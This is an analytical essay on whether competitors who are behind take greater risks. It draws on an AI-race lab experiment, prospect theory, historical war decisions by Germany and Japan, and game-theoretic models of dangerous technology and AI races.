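Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied this question in a simplified technology race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs, and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Each person received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more, depending on the choices made.

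In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps. If both played safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money in that round, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each.

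Unsafe moves could also cause a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Over nine rounds, players with a consistent strategy would earn the following amounts on average.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Each player, both always safe | Each player, both always unsafe | Always unsafe, against a safe rival | Always safe, against an unsafe rival |
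|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

An unsafe move earned 1.4 units more in that round than a safe one, whatever the rival did. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, each unsafe move also raised a winner's chance of losing everything by 6.7 percentage points, an average loss of about 7 units. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could take the extra 1.4 units without expecting that loss.

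When the maximum was 90%, a player facing a rival who was always unsafe would have done better to fall behind on purpose. The player could play safe once and then unsafe for the rest of the race, finishing half a step behind and earning 16.6 units with no danger of a setback. Matching the rival from the start would earn only 6.8 on average. A trailing player who made an unsafe move might therefore have been trying to win or might have given up on winning.

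Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither of the two main ones. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but about 56% of choices were unsafe in both versions. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to matter. Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-toss gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. That choice did not predict how often the participant played unsafe.

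The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. Unsafe moves made up 64% of choices in that version, significantly more than in the other two. So players responded to a large difference in danger, but not to the difference the researchers had planned to test.

The finding about position comes from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers had not set out to test. Fernández Domingos and Han estimated how a player's lead affected the odds of an unsafe move, depending on what both players had done in the previous round. When both had moved safely, a one-step lead was associated with fewer unsafe moves (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Adding up their estimated coefficients gives the effect of a one-step lead in the other cases.

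| Moves in the previous round | Effect of a one-step lead on the log-odds of playing unsafe | Chance of playing unsafe, if it would otherwise be 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Being ahead clearly lowered unsafe play only when both players had played safe in the previous round. Such rounds were a minority, since players chose unsafe 58% of the time. After playing unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han report significance tests for the −0.296 and for their adjustments to it, but not for the other three totals.

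The result also depends on how they set up the analysis. When they left out the player's first move, the effect after two safe moves was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler version that ignored the combinations of previous moves, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe. The preregistered type of analysis gave a coefficient for position close to the main one, but with p = 0.064. These figures don't justify the claim in the paper's title that falling behind "drives" unsafe development.

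The rival's last move predicted unsafe play better than position did. In the analysis that gave the −0.296, if a player had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%. Players may have been copying their rivals, retaliating or trying not to fall behind. This effect was also weaker in the registered analysis (p = 0.057), but it was large and highly significant in all the main analyses.

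Players created their own leads, which is part of the difficulty. A player gets ahead by choosing unsafe when the rival chooses safe, so people who like unsafe moves tend to be in front. That makes leaders look reckless even if being ahead makes each of them more careful. An experimenter could avoid the problem by giving a head start to a randomly chosen player in each pair.

The game also tests a different choice from the one in the theory of gambling for resurrection. An unsafe move always advanced a player by exactly 1.5 steps, so it was a faster way to move rather than a long shot. A setback harmed only the player who took the risk. The experiment shows that people will often accept a serious risk to themselves in exchange for speed, even when that risk is as high as 90%, but it provides only weak evidence that those who are behind do so more often than those who are ahead.

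### Losses, threats and calculation

A competitor who is behind may take more risk without calculating whether it will help. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The average loss from the gamble was 3,200, yet 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to seek risk when every option looks like a loss.

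A simple version of the theory shows how this could lead someone to accept a bad bet even with no prize for winning and no one else to cover the loss. Suppose the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size, so that losing 100 feels like −10 and losing 200 feels like −14.1. Someone who is 100 down is offered a bet of another 100 with a 40% chance of winning, a bet that loses 20 on average. Declining leaves them at −10. Betting gives them a 40% chance of getting back to zero and a 60% chance of −14.1, an average of −8.5, so they bet. They would have refused the same bet before losing anything, because the likelier loss would outweigh the possible gain.

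In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), the psychologists Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton predicted nearly the opposite for organisations. They argued that people under threat consider less information and fall back on familiar responses, while their leaders take tighter control. A threatened company would cut costs and stick to what it knows instead of trying something bold. But if the market has changed, continuing with an old product may be the most dangerous choice, even though nobody in the company sees it as a gamble.

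Each explanation fits some of the evidence, and some findings fit more than one. The managers Kempf and colleagues studied took less risk when their jobs were in danger, as threat-rigidity predicts, but managers who had calculated what they would lose if dismissed would do the same. Distressed banks also become more cautious on average, which either rigidity or supervision could explain. The weightlifters' extra risk in fourth place looks like a response to the value of a medal, but it could also be a response to loss if athletes just outside the medals treat third place as their reference point.

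In an experiment covered by Brookins and colleagues' review, Linde and Sonnemans (2012) found that people took less risk when they could earn at most as much as a peer than when they were sure to earn at least as much. The simplest application of prospect theory to rivalry, which treats the peer's earnings as the reference point, predicts the opposite. But prospect theory leaves the choice of reference point open, so a single result like this can't rule it out.

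Better tests would change one part of the situation in a way that leads the three explanations to different predictions.

| Change for a competitor who is behind | Calculated gambling | Risk-seeking over losses | Threat-rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay depends on the absolute result instead of rank | Stops taking bad bets | Keeps taking them while it feels behind | Stays cautious |
| The leader begins to copy its bet | Switches to a different bet | Has no reason to switch | Keeps to the familiar course |
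| Only a recovery can save its job | Takes more risk | Takes more risk | Becomes more cautious |

Existing experiments give partial results for two of these tests. Dijk and colleagues' subjects who were behind chose long shots even when their rank didn't affect their pay, which is hard to explain as calculation about money. Nieken and Sliwka's subjects adjusted to the correlation between their gambles and their opponents', which a simple reaction to losing doesn't easily explain. People probably both calculate and react to losing. The balance may depend on how clearly they can see the odds, which are much clearer in a laboratory contest with two options than in most real competitions.

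The third test requires competitors who will lose everything unless they recover, and researchers have rarely been able to study such people closely. Fund managers who are far behind are the nearest case here, but many of them can keep their jobs by avoiding further trouble. A useful study would separate managers who could still save their jobs by being careful from those who could not. Calculation predicts that the first group will be cautious and the second will gamble, while threat-rigidity predicts that both will be cautious.

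Records of how an organization made a decision would be more informative than the amount of risk alone. Threat-rigidity implies that a struggling company will consult fewer people and consider fewer options. A company gambling deliberately would have compared its chances with and without the risky project, and should have dropped it once a safer way to catch up became available. If managers continued the project after that, they either misjudged the odds or were unwilling to accept the loss.

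## When do losing governments gamble?

Governments at war leave unusually full records of their decisions, so historians can often tell how leaders judged their chances of winning. A country loses more lives and territory in a crushing defeat than in a mild one, but a leader who would lose office, freedom or life either way does not share the extra loss.

Suppose a government that is losing a war can accept a small defeat now or fight on with a risky new strategy. The strategy has a one-in-five chance of bringing an acceptable peace and otherwise ends in a crushing defeat. The leader will go to prison after any defeat. In this invented example, an acceptable peace is scored as 0.

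| Result | Country | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a small defeat | −20 | −100 |
| Fight on and succeed (1 in 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Fight on and fail (4 in 5) | −60 | −100 |
| Average from fighting on | −48 | −80 |

On average, fighting on leaves the country 28 worse off than settling would, but it leaves the leader 20 better off. If the country lost 600 instead of 60 in the crushing defeat, the leader's average gain from fighting on would still be 20.

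### The dilemma for voters

Downs and Rocke treat a leader as the citizens' agent. Citizens see how a war turns out but not how good the odds were at the start, so they can't easily tell bad luck from recklessness. The obvious remedy is to remove leaders who lose.

Suppose citizens value a victory at 40 and a defeat at −60, so they favor a war only if the chance of winning is above 60%. The leader values staying in office at 100 and the glory of a victory at 20. If citizens never removed a leader for losing, this leader would start any war with some chance of victory. If they always did, the leader would start a war only if the chance of winning was above 83%. The threat of removal therefore prevents every war the citizens would oppose, but also some they would favor.

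Once a war is going badly, the same threat of losing office prolongs it. A leader who will be removed for settling does better by fighting on, even if the chance of victory is only 5%. Citizens could promise to keep a leader who settles early, but then an ambitious leader could start a hopeless war, settle when it went wrong and stay in office.

A graded punishment would avoid this in principle. Suppose a leader who settles has a 30% chance of losing office, while one who fights on and loses is certain to lose it. The leader would then start only the wars that citizens favor, and would settle if the chance of victory fell to 10%. But this works only if citizens punish leaders as promised. Goemans and Fey point out that voters would benefit from being able to bind themselves to spare leaders who start from a weak position, but after a bad outcome they have no reason to do so.

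### What happens to leaders who lose

In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared what happened to defeated leaders under three types of government. Some stayed in power, some lost power, and some lost power and were also exiled, imprisoned or killed. Only the leaders of mixed regimes, which lie between democracies and dictatorships, were likely to lose power and be punished in one of these ways whether they lost moderately or disastrously.

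A dictator can often use force to survive the anger that follows a modest defeat. An elected leader may lose office but can usually return safely to private life. The rulers of a mixed regime have shut much of the population out of power but cannot fully suppress it, so they are vulnerable and have made dangerous enemies. If the chance of success is again one in five, simplified versions of the three leaders would face these payoffs.

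| Leader | Small defeat | Crushing defeat | Average from fighting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0 | −100 | −80 |
| Elected leader | −20 | −20 | −16 |
| Leader of a mixed regime | −100 | −100 | −80 |

The dictator settles. The elected leader has some reason to fight on, because a crushing defeat is no worse personally than a small one. But the elected leader gains only 4 by fighting on, while the leader of the mixed regime gains 20. The country loses 28 if either fights on, so the elected leader will settle if a point of the country's loss matters at least a seventh as much as a point of personal loss. The leader of the mixed regime will settle only if it matters at least five-sevenths as much.

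Goemans found that wars with a mixed regime on the losing side lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides. The theory predicts this, but long wars may cause harsh punishments as well as result from them, because a leader who loses after four years of heavy casualties will have angered more people than one who settles after four months.

Other researchers question the focus on type of government. They disagree about whether the outcomes of wars affect the tenure of democratic leaders or autocrats more. *War outcomes and leader tenure* traces this disagreement to two neglected factors: whether people hold the leader responsible for entering the war, and whether the country's institutions make it possible to remove the leader, which varies greatly among countries that are not democracies. If responsibility matters, a successor who inherits a losing war can end it at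 less personal risk than the leader who began it.

*Success Breeds Success* (2008) examined every election since the Second World War in the United States, Britain, Israel and India, and found that voters were far more likely to punish leaders for a defeat if the opposition had not supported the war. A prime minister whose rivals voted for the war therefore has less to fear from admitting that it has failed. But these studies measure what happens to leaders after a war. Testing whether leaders foresee the punishment and gamble to escape it requires evidence from the decisions themselves.

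### Why the winning side may not offer a way out

If a gamble would harm both countries, the winning side could offer the loser terms good enough to prevent it. Goemans and Fey model this bargain and find that it can fail even when both leaders agree about everything, including the odds.

Suppose two countries are fighting over a territory. The winning side's leader must get half of it to stay in office, while the losing side's leader needs two-thirds, perhaps because its public has suffered more. If the war continues on its present course, the winning side will get 80% and the losing side 20%. The losing leader's best gamble still yields 20% on average, with a 30% chance of two-thirds of the territory and a 70% chance of nothing.

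To prevent that gamble, the winning leader would have to concede about two-thirds of the territory, and would then lose office. Letting the enemy gamble gives the winning leader a 70% chance of staying in office, so the war goes on. If the losing leader needed only a third, the winning leader could concede that much, keep two-thirds and be certain of staying in office. When each leader depends on a large group of supporters, such a settlement is possible only if the shares the two leaders need add up to no more than the whole territory.

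In the model, only one side can make an offer and war has no costs. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold without these simplifications. Adding costs would make the result more troubling, because leaders who strictly prefer to gamble would accept some destruction to do so.

### Germany, 1917

Goemans also wrote a book about why the First World War lasted so long, and the model's main example comes from the same war. On 9 January 1917, Germany's leaders decided on unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries. The decision was likely to bring the United States into the war, and it did so that April.

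According to Goemans and Fey, Germany's rulers needed more from the war than Britain's did. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in the German parliament before the war, but the landowners and industrialists who dominated the state refused to share power with them. These elites hoped instead to reward the working class with conquered land and to make the enemy pay for the war. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. British leaders could offer the vote as a reward, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate.

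Erich Ludendorff, who directed the German army with Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war went on. A report to the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister summed up the Germans' view that their side could not fight on after 1917 with any prospect of success. British terms did not offer an easy exit either. In December 1916 Prime Minister David Lloyd George demanded full restitution and reparation and blamed the war on Prussia's "military caste", the people who would have had to accept his terms.

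They also knew the submarine campaign could end badly. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed it as a gamble with Germany's existence. After a meeting of the military chiefs on 8 January, Hindenburg noted that they expected war with America. Ludendorff did not expect submarines to defeat England, but he hoped that a shortage of ships would make it ready for "a sensible peace." When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the naval staff asked him what he expected to happen in the autumn if an exhausted Germany had to beg for peace.

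Germany's submarine campaign comes close to a deliberate gamble, but misjudgment also played a part. In December 1916 the chief of the naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Submarines passed that figure in the spring, but Britain introduced convoys and kept fighting. Anyone who believed the forecast would have thought the campaign a good bet for Germany as well as for its rulers. Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign widened the spread of outcomes without improving the average. The documents support the first claim better than the second, because none of the decision-makers seems to have worked out the average outcome. Several of the frankest statements also come from memoirs by men who had to explain the defeat.

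Goemans and Fey reject the idea that Germany was trying to signal its resolve, because it had started such campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and called them off under American pressure. This objection is weaker than it looks, since going ahead while expecting war with America would show more resolve than the two abandoned campaigns. Goemans and Fey have a better answer to the suggestion that Germany needed generous terms because it feared its enemies would break a peace agreement. At the end of 1916, Germany was willing to restore Belgium on conditions, even though this would have made a future attack from the west harder to stop.

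The best evidence for the theory is that Germany increased its demands in December 1916 while its leaders were growing more pessimistic. A government thinking only of the country's prospects should have asked for less. Most of the additional demands were for economic gains that could reward the German public, as one would expect if the rulers needed some minimum result to survive.

The immediate threat to Bethmann Hollweg himself came from colleagues who wanted the gamble, so he had reason to support it whatever he thought of its chances. Hans Peter Hanssen, a member of parliament, wrote in his diary on 20 December that the chancellor's days in office were numbered unless he gave way on submarines. The chancellor gave way, but lost his post in July anyway.

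### Germany, 1918

Germany's position briefly improved when Russia left the war, because the army could move troops to the west before large numbers of Americans arrived. Ludendorff attacked in March 1918. When Prince Max of Baden, the future chancellor, asked what would happen if the offensive failed, Ludendorff answered that Germany would have to perish. The army gained ground but lost hundreds of thousands of men it could not replace, and by the end of September Ludendorff was demanding an armistice.

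This decision is harder to classify than the decision of January 1917, even though Ludendorff's answer sounds like a gambler's. Germany was at its strongest in the west that spring and expected to weaken from then on, so attacking early made some military sense. Attacking without first using that strength to seek a compromise, for instance by giving up Belgium outright, was more questionable. A compromise might have been better for the country than staking the army on one campaign, but it would not have given the rulers the gains they thought they needed.

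Honor explains Germany's last gamble of the war better than calculation does. In October 1918, while the government was seeking an armistice, the German naval command planned a final attack on the much stronger British fleet. Even a successful battle could hardly have changed the outcome, and senior officers justified the plan by the honor of the navy. The sailors who would have died in the attack refused to sail, and their mutiny grew into the revolution that Germany's rulers had feared. The Kaiser fled to the Netherlands, but the generals fared better, and Hindenburg was president of Germany by 1925.

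### Fighting before decline

A state that attacks because it expects to be weaker later is fighting a preventive war. It need not be losing or have a leader who is shielded from the consequences. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that such wars happen because a rising state cannot commit to not using its future strength.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning today, so it can expect 60 from fighting. In ten years its chance will be 30%. Its rival could then expect 60 from a war and would have no reason to leave it more than 40. Leaving aside what happens in the meantime, the declining state does better to fight now. Both states would prefer a permanent division of 65 to 35 over war, but nothing would stop the rival from breaking it once the rival was stronger.

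Unlike a gamble for resurrection, war in this example is the better choice for the country on average, even if its leader personally bears every loss. A promise of safe retirement might persuade a gambling leader to settle, but it would not reassure a state that fears decline, which needs a reason to believe its rival will keep an agreement.

### Japan, 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937. After its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil. Most of Japan's oil came from America, and its reserves would last about two years in peacetime and less in a major war. To restore the supply, Japan would have had to make concessions over China and Indochina that its army rejected.

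The Japanese leaders who chose war planned to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and hold out until the Americans tired of fighting. They did not expect to conquer the United States. They also relied on Germany to defeat Britain or at least keep the Allies busy in Europe. The war planners could describe the opening campaigns in detail, but their ideas about how the war would end were mostly hopes. Isoroku Yamamoto, the admiral who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, told the prime minister that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow.

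Japan's leaders were more certain about what would happen if they waited. Japan's navy had about 70% of the American fleet's tonnage in 1941, and planners expected that figure to fall to about 30% by 1944 as new American ships entered service. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, warned that Japan would become a third-class country within a few years if it did nothing.

Fear of decline therefore explains the timing of the attack better than it explains the German decision of 1917. But the loss of oil was a decline that Japan might have reversed by withdrawing from China. Its leaders doubted that the Americans would stop at that demand, which is the problem of trust that Powell describes. They also could not easily tell an army that had lost well over a hundred thousand men there that it had fought for nothing. Prospect theory fits this reluctance, since withdrawal meant accepting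 a sure loss.

Pride and misjudgment mattered as well. Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, argued that war might ruin Japan, but that a nation that submitted without fighting would have lost its spirit. Japan's plan depended on Americans growing weary of the war, and its leaders badly underestimated how the attack on Pearl Harbor would unite them. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the United States miscalculated and provoked Japan into war without meaning to. Goemans and Fey suggest that Japan's leaders may instead have been gambling as Germany's had, but they do not check this against Japanese records.

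Those leaders did have reason to fear for themselves. Young officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932 and several senior statesmen in 1936. Emperor Hirohito said in 1946 that vetoing the war would have led to a coup, although by then he had good reason to excuse himself. This danger came from making peace and would have existed even if Japan had not been losing anything.

It is harder to show that Japan's leaders had nothing more to lose from a crushing defeat. Fumimaro Konoe, Tojo's predecessor, resigned in October 1941 after failing to reach an agreement with the Americans, and he kept his freedom. Tojo could probably have left office as safely, but after Japan's defeat the Allies hanged him in 1948.

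## When would a laggard risk a disaster that harms everyone?

Some gambles can ruin the gambler along with everyone else. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end complex life on Earth. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but the physicists remained worried until they tested the bomb in 1945. The usual reason to gamble from a losing position is that someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a bank's owners leave a failed bet to the deposit insurer. That reason seems to be missing here, because nobody could have escaped a burning atmosphere.

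Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, use a mathematical model to study when competing states would take such risks anyway. They consider technologies such as military AI, which might wrongly report an imminent attack and start a war that neither side wanted. They marked their draft as preliminary and do not seem to have published a final version.

### Deploy now or learn more

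In the model, two states race to use a technology that would give the first to succeed a decisive advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has the same chance of moving up a level. Both states see each other's level, then decide simultaneously whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state can deploy any version up to its own level, so a state at level 2 can choose the level-2 version, which is at the limit of what it understands, or a less powerful level-1 version that it understands better.

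A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on. More powerful versions are more likely to win. A version's danger depends on how well the state deploying it understands it, so a level-1 version is riskier when deployed by a state at level 1 than by a state at level 2. If both states deploy in the same period, the more powerful version gets the first chance to end the race. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides which goes first. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

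The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which lies between 0 and 1. A rival's victory is a minor setback when *e* is 0.1 and nearly as bad as the disaster when *e* is 0.9. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

### A laggard with one chance

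The race in the paper can last many periods, but a simpler version with one decision, which is not from the paper, shows the laggard's main incentive. Suppose the leader is certain to win unless the laggard deploys its technology today. Deploying gives the laggard a 19% chance of victory and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. In the remaining 70% of cases, deploying has no effect and the leader wins.

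If *e* is 0.6, waiting gives the laggard −0.6. Deploying gives it −0.11 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.53, so it deploys. If *e* is 0.3, waiting gives it −0.3 and deploying −0.32, so it waits. In general, a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits will deploy if the risk of disaster is below *e* times the chance that its deployment ends the race. That limit is 18% in the first case and 9% in the second.

The gamble makes the two states worse off overall. When *e* is 0.6, it raises the laggard's average payoff by 0.07 but lowers the leader's from 0 to −0.22, because the leader now faces a 19% chance of losing and an 11% chance of disaster. A victory for the laggard only changes which state loses, whereas a disaster hurts both. People in other countries would also suffer from a disaster, even if they don't care who wins. This is still gambling for resurrection, even though the laggard would bear its full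 share of the disaster.

The laggard's calculation would be the same if a failure harmed only itself. Stafford and colleagues examine that case and find that their main results still hold, but the leader loses a reason to hurry. When a disaster would harm both states, the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard can cause one.

### How enmity replaces limited liability

Like the owners of a failing bank, who can lose only what they still have in it, a laggard that expects defeat has a limited downside. It would lose 1 − *e* if disaster happened instead of defeat, and gain *e* if it won. It will therefore accept a gamble in which disaster is up to *e*/(1 − *e*) times as likely as victory.

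| Enmity | Extra loss if the laggard causes a disaster | Largest disaster risk it would accept for a 10% chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

High enmity encourages risk-taking as limited liability does, but unlike a failing bank's owners, a laggard is deterred by a larger disaster if the laggard itself would suffer more. If the disaster became ten times as bad for the laggard while defeat stayed the same, *e* would fall from 0.6 to 0.06, and the laggard would accept a disaster risk of only about 0.6% for a 10% chance of victory. But *e* would stay at 0.6 if the disaster became worse only for other people, because their losses don't enter the laggard's payoff.

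Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity can be high because the states are bitter rivals or because the technology would greatly change the balance between them. Even bitter rivals have little reason to risk a catastrophe over a slightly better fighter jet.

A government's enmity can also differ from its country's. Suppose defeat would be 0.3 times as bad as a disaster for the population, but 0.9 times as bad for a ruler who expects to lose power and go to prison. With the 11% risk and 30% chance used above, the ruler would deploy even though the country would be better off waiting. Germany's rulers in 1917 faced a similar conflict between their own interests and the country's. The models leave out this conflict because they treat each state as a single actor.

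### Why a gap can be riskier than a tie

Stafford and colleagues find that a race between two states can be more dangerous when one is behind than when they are level, provided that enmity is high and the laggard's technology gives it a reasonable chance of winning. They compare this to a footrace. Runners far behind give up, while runners who are neck and neck can hope to win fairly and have something to lose by cheating. But a runner who is slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

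Their Proposition 2 makes this exact. It compares a gap, in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, to a tie, in which both are at level 2. The result depends on *e* multiplied by the chance that a level-1 deployment ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. This is the same product as in the one-decision example.

- If the product is at most twice the disaster risk of a level-1 deployment by a state at level 2, neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk.
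- Above that point, but no higher than a second threshold called τ, the tie is riskier.
- Above τ, the gap is riskier.

The first threshold comes from the case where two states are tied. If both wait until one masters the technology, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose half of *e*. Deploying the level-1 version early is worthwhile only if its disaster risk is less than half of *e* times the chance that it ends the race.

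The second threshold, τ, is the point at which the laggard is willing to gamble. Stafford and colleagues prove that τ exists but give no simple formula for it. In one of their examples, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge causes a disaster 11% of the time, and deploying one level below that limit causes one 1% of the time. The first threshold is then 0.02, and τ is between 0.02 and 0.15. The one-decision condition would put τ at 0.11.

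In the same illustration, a level-2 version ends the race 25% of the time, and each state has a 1% chance per period of learning more. Suppose a level-1 version ends the race 14% of the time. A laggard that deploys it has a 3% chance of victory and an 11% chance of disaster, while a state at level 2 that deploys it has a 13% chance of victory and a 1% chance of disaster. Under the model's rules, the risks that the race will eventually end in disaster are as follows.

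| Enmity | Behavior when one state is behind | Disaster risk, gap | Disaster risk, tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Both wait | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | Laggard waits, leader deploys the level-1 version | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Both deploy the level-1 version | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.9, gambling raises the laggard's chance of winning the race from about 2.5% to 11% and the chance of disaster from 7% to 41%. The laggard's average payoff rises slightly, from −0.88 to −0.84, while the leader's falls from −0.09 to −0.51. If the laggard caught up, it would still deploy the level-1 version, but it would know how to do so at a 1% risk instead of 11%.

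A hopeless laggard would wait instead, even at an enmity of 0.9, if deploying gave it only a 0.5% chance of victory and still an 11% chance of disaster. The risk of disaster would then be about 8%. Such a laggard resembles a contestant past the drop-out point, except that it stays in the race and hopes to learn more. As it starts to catch up, the race first becomes more dangerous and then becomes safer.

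Proposition 2 ranks the two situations by risk but doesn't measure the difference, which the middle rows of the table show can be small. At an enmity of 0.5, the tie is riskier by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, because the leader deploys the same version whether or not its rival has caught up. The gap is clearly safer than the tie only at an enmity of 0.15, where the leader feels secure enough to wait. At these settings, a hostile and capable laggard raises the risk far more than a weak one lowers it.

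The proposition assumes that the level-1 version is fairly safe for a state at level 2. It also assumes that the disaster risk at the limit of a state's knowledge is intermediate, so that a desperate laggard would accept it but a tied state would not. Finally, learning must be either slow or fast. In both cases, a laggard that waits has little hope of winning. If learning is slow, the leader will probably win by deploying early, and if it is fast, by mastering the technology first. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations for many other settings.

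The pattern also holds if level 3 is no safer than the others, or if more than two states compete. With three states, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement at moderate levels of enmity. A more serious limitation is that the model often has several equilibria (stable combinations of strategies), and the results describe the safest of them. States that distrust each other might end up in a worse one. Stafford and colleagues also caution against treating their result as a general argument for helping laggards catch up.

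### Safer technology, riskier race

Making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can increase the overall chance of disaster, because states may then be willing to use it. In the one-decision example with an enmity of 0.6, the laggard deploys if the risk of disaster from doing so is below 18%. It therefore waits if the risk is 20%. If better engineering lowers the risk to 15%, it deploys, and the overall chance of disaster rises from zero to 15%.

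Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in the full race. In one illustration, enmity is 0.3 and a level-1 version ends the race half the time. If deploying at the limit of one's knowledge causes a disaster more than about 20% of the time, the leader and laggard both wait. Between 17% and 20%, only the laggard waits. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version available. The laggard's limit is slightly higher than the 15% predicted by the one-decision condition, partly because waiting doesn't protect the laggard from a disaster caused by the leader.

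Once everyone is deploying the most powerful version, further safety improvements do reduce the risk. This point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states were already willing to deploy the dangerous version. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire among rivals who had been cautious because their enmity was only moderate. In the model, lowering enmity never makes the safest equilibrium more dangerous.

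### Models in which the close race is the dangerous one

An older model suggests the opposite. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0; otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*.

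When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth at most 0.2. Losing is worth (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. If the lead disappeared, both teams would keep undercutting each other's safety until neither took any precautions.

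The laggard in this race never wins, so it never causes a disaster itself. It adds danger only by forcing the leader to hurry. A leader with a large lead doesn't need to hurry and can take full precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' race, by contrast, a laggard can deploy an immature version of the technology and sometimes succeed, however far behind it is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the role of luck vary. In their model, a state whose performance is *d* ahead of its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

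More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small cut in safety gives a larger increase in the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as research matures. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily in secret. This fits their suggestion, but the outbreak of war would have encouraged secrecy and spending even if the science had not advanced.

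In the basic version of their model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but they also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. The table below shows disaster risks calculated from their equations for two states that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.9. In the last two columns *m* is 5, and in the last column the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

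| Lead in capability | Leader always wins | Luck matters | Luck matters and both states' tests are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 41% | 75% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 59% |

When luck is the only added factor, a close race is still the most dangerous. In a tie, both states choose a safety level of 0.44. With a gap of 0.5, the laggard lowers its level to 0.36, but the race is safer overall because the leader raises its own to 0.69 and wins 70% of the time.

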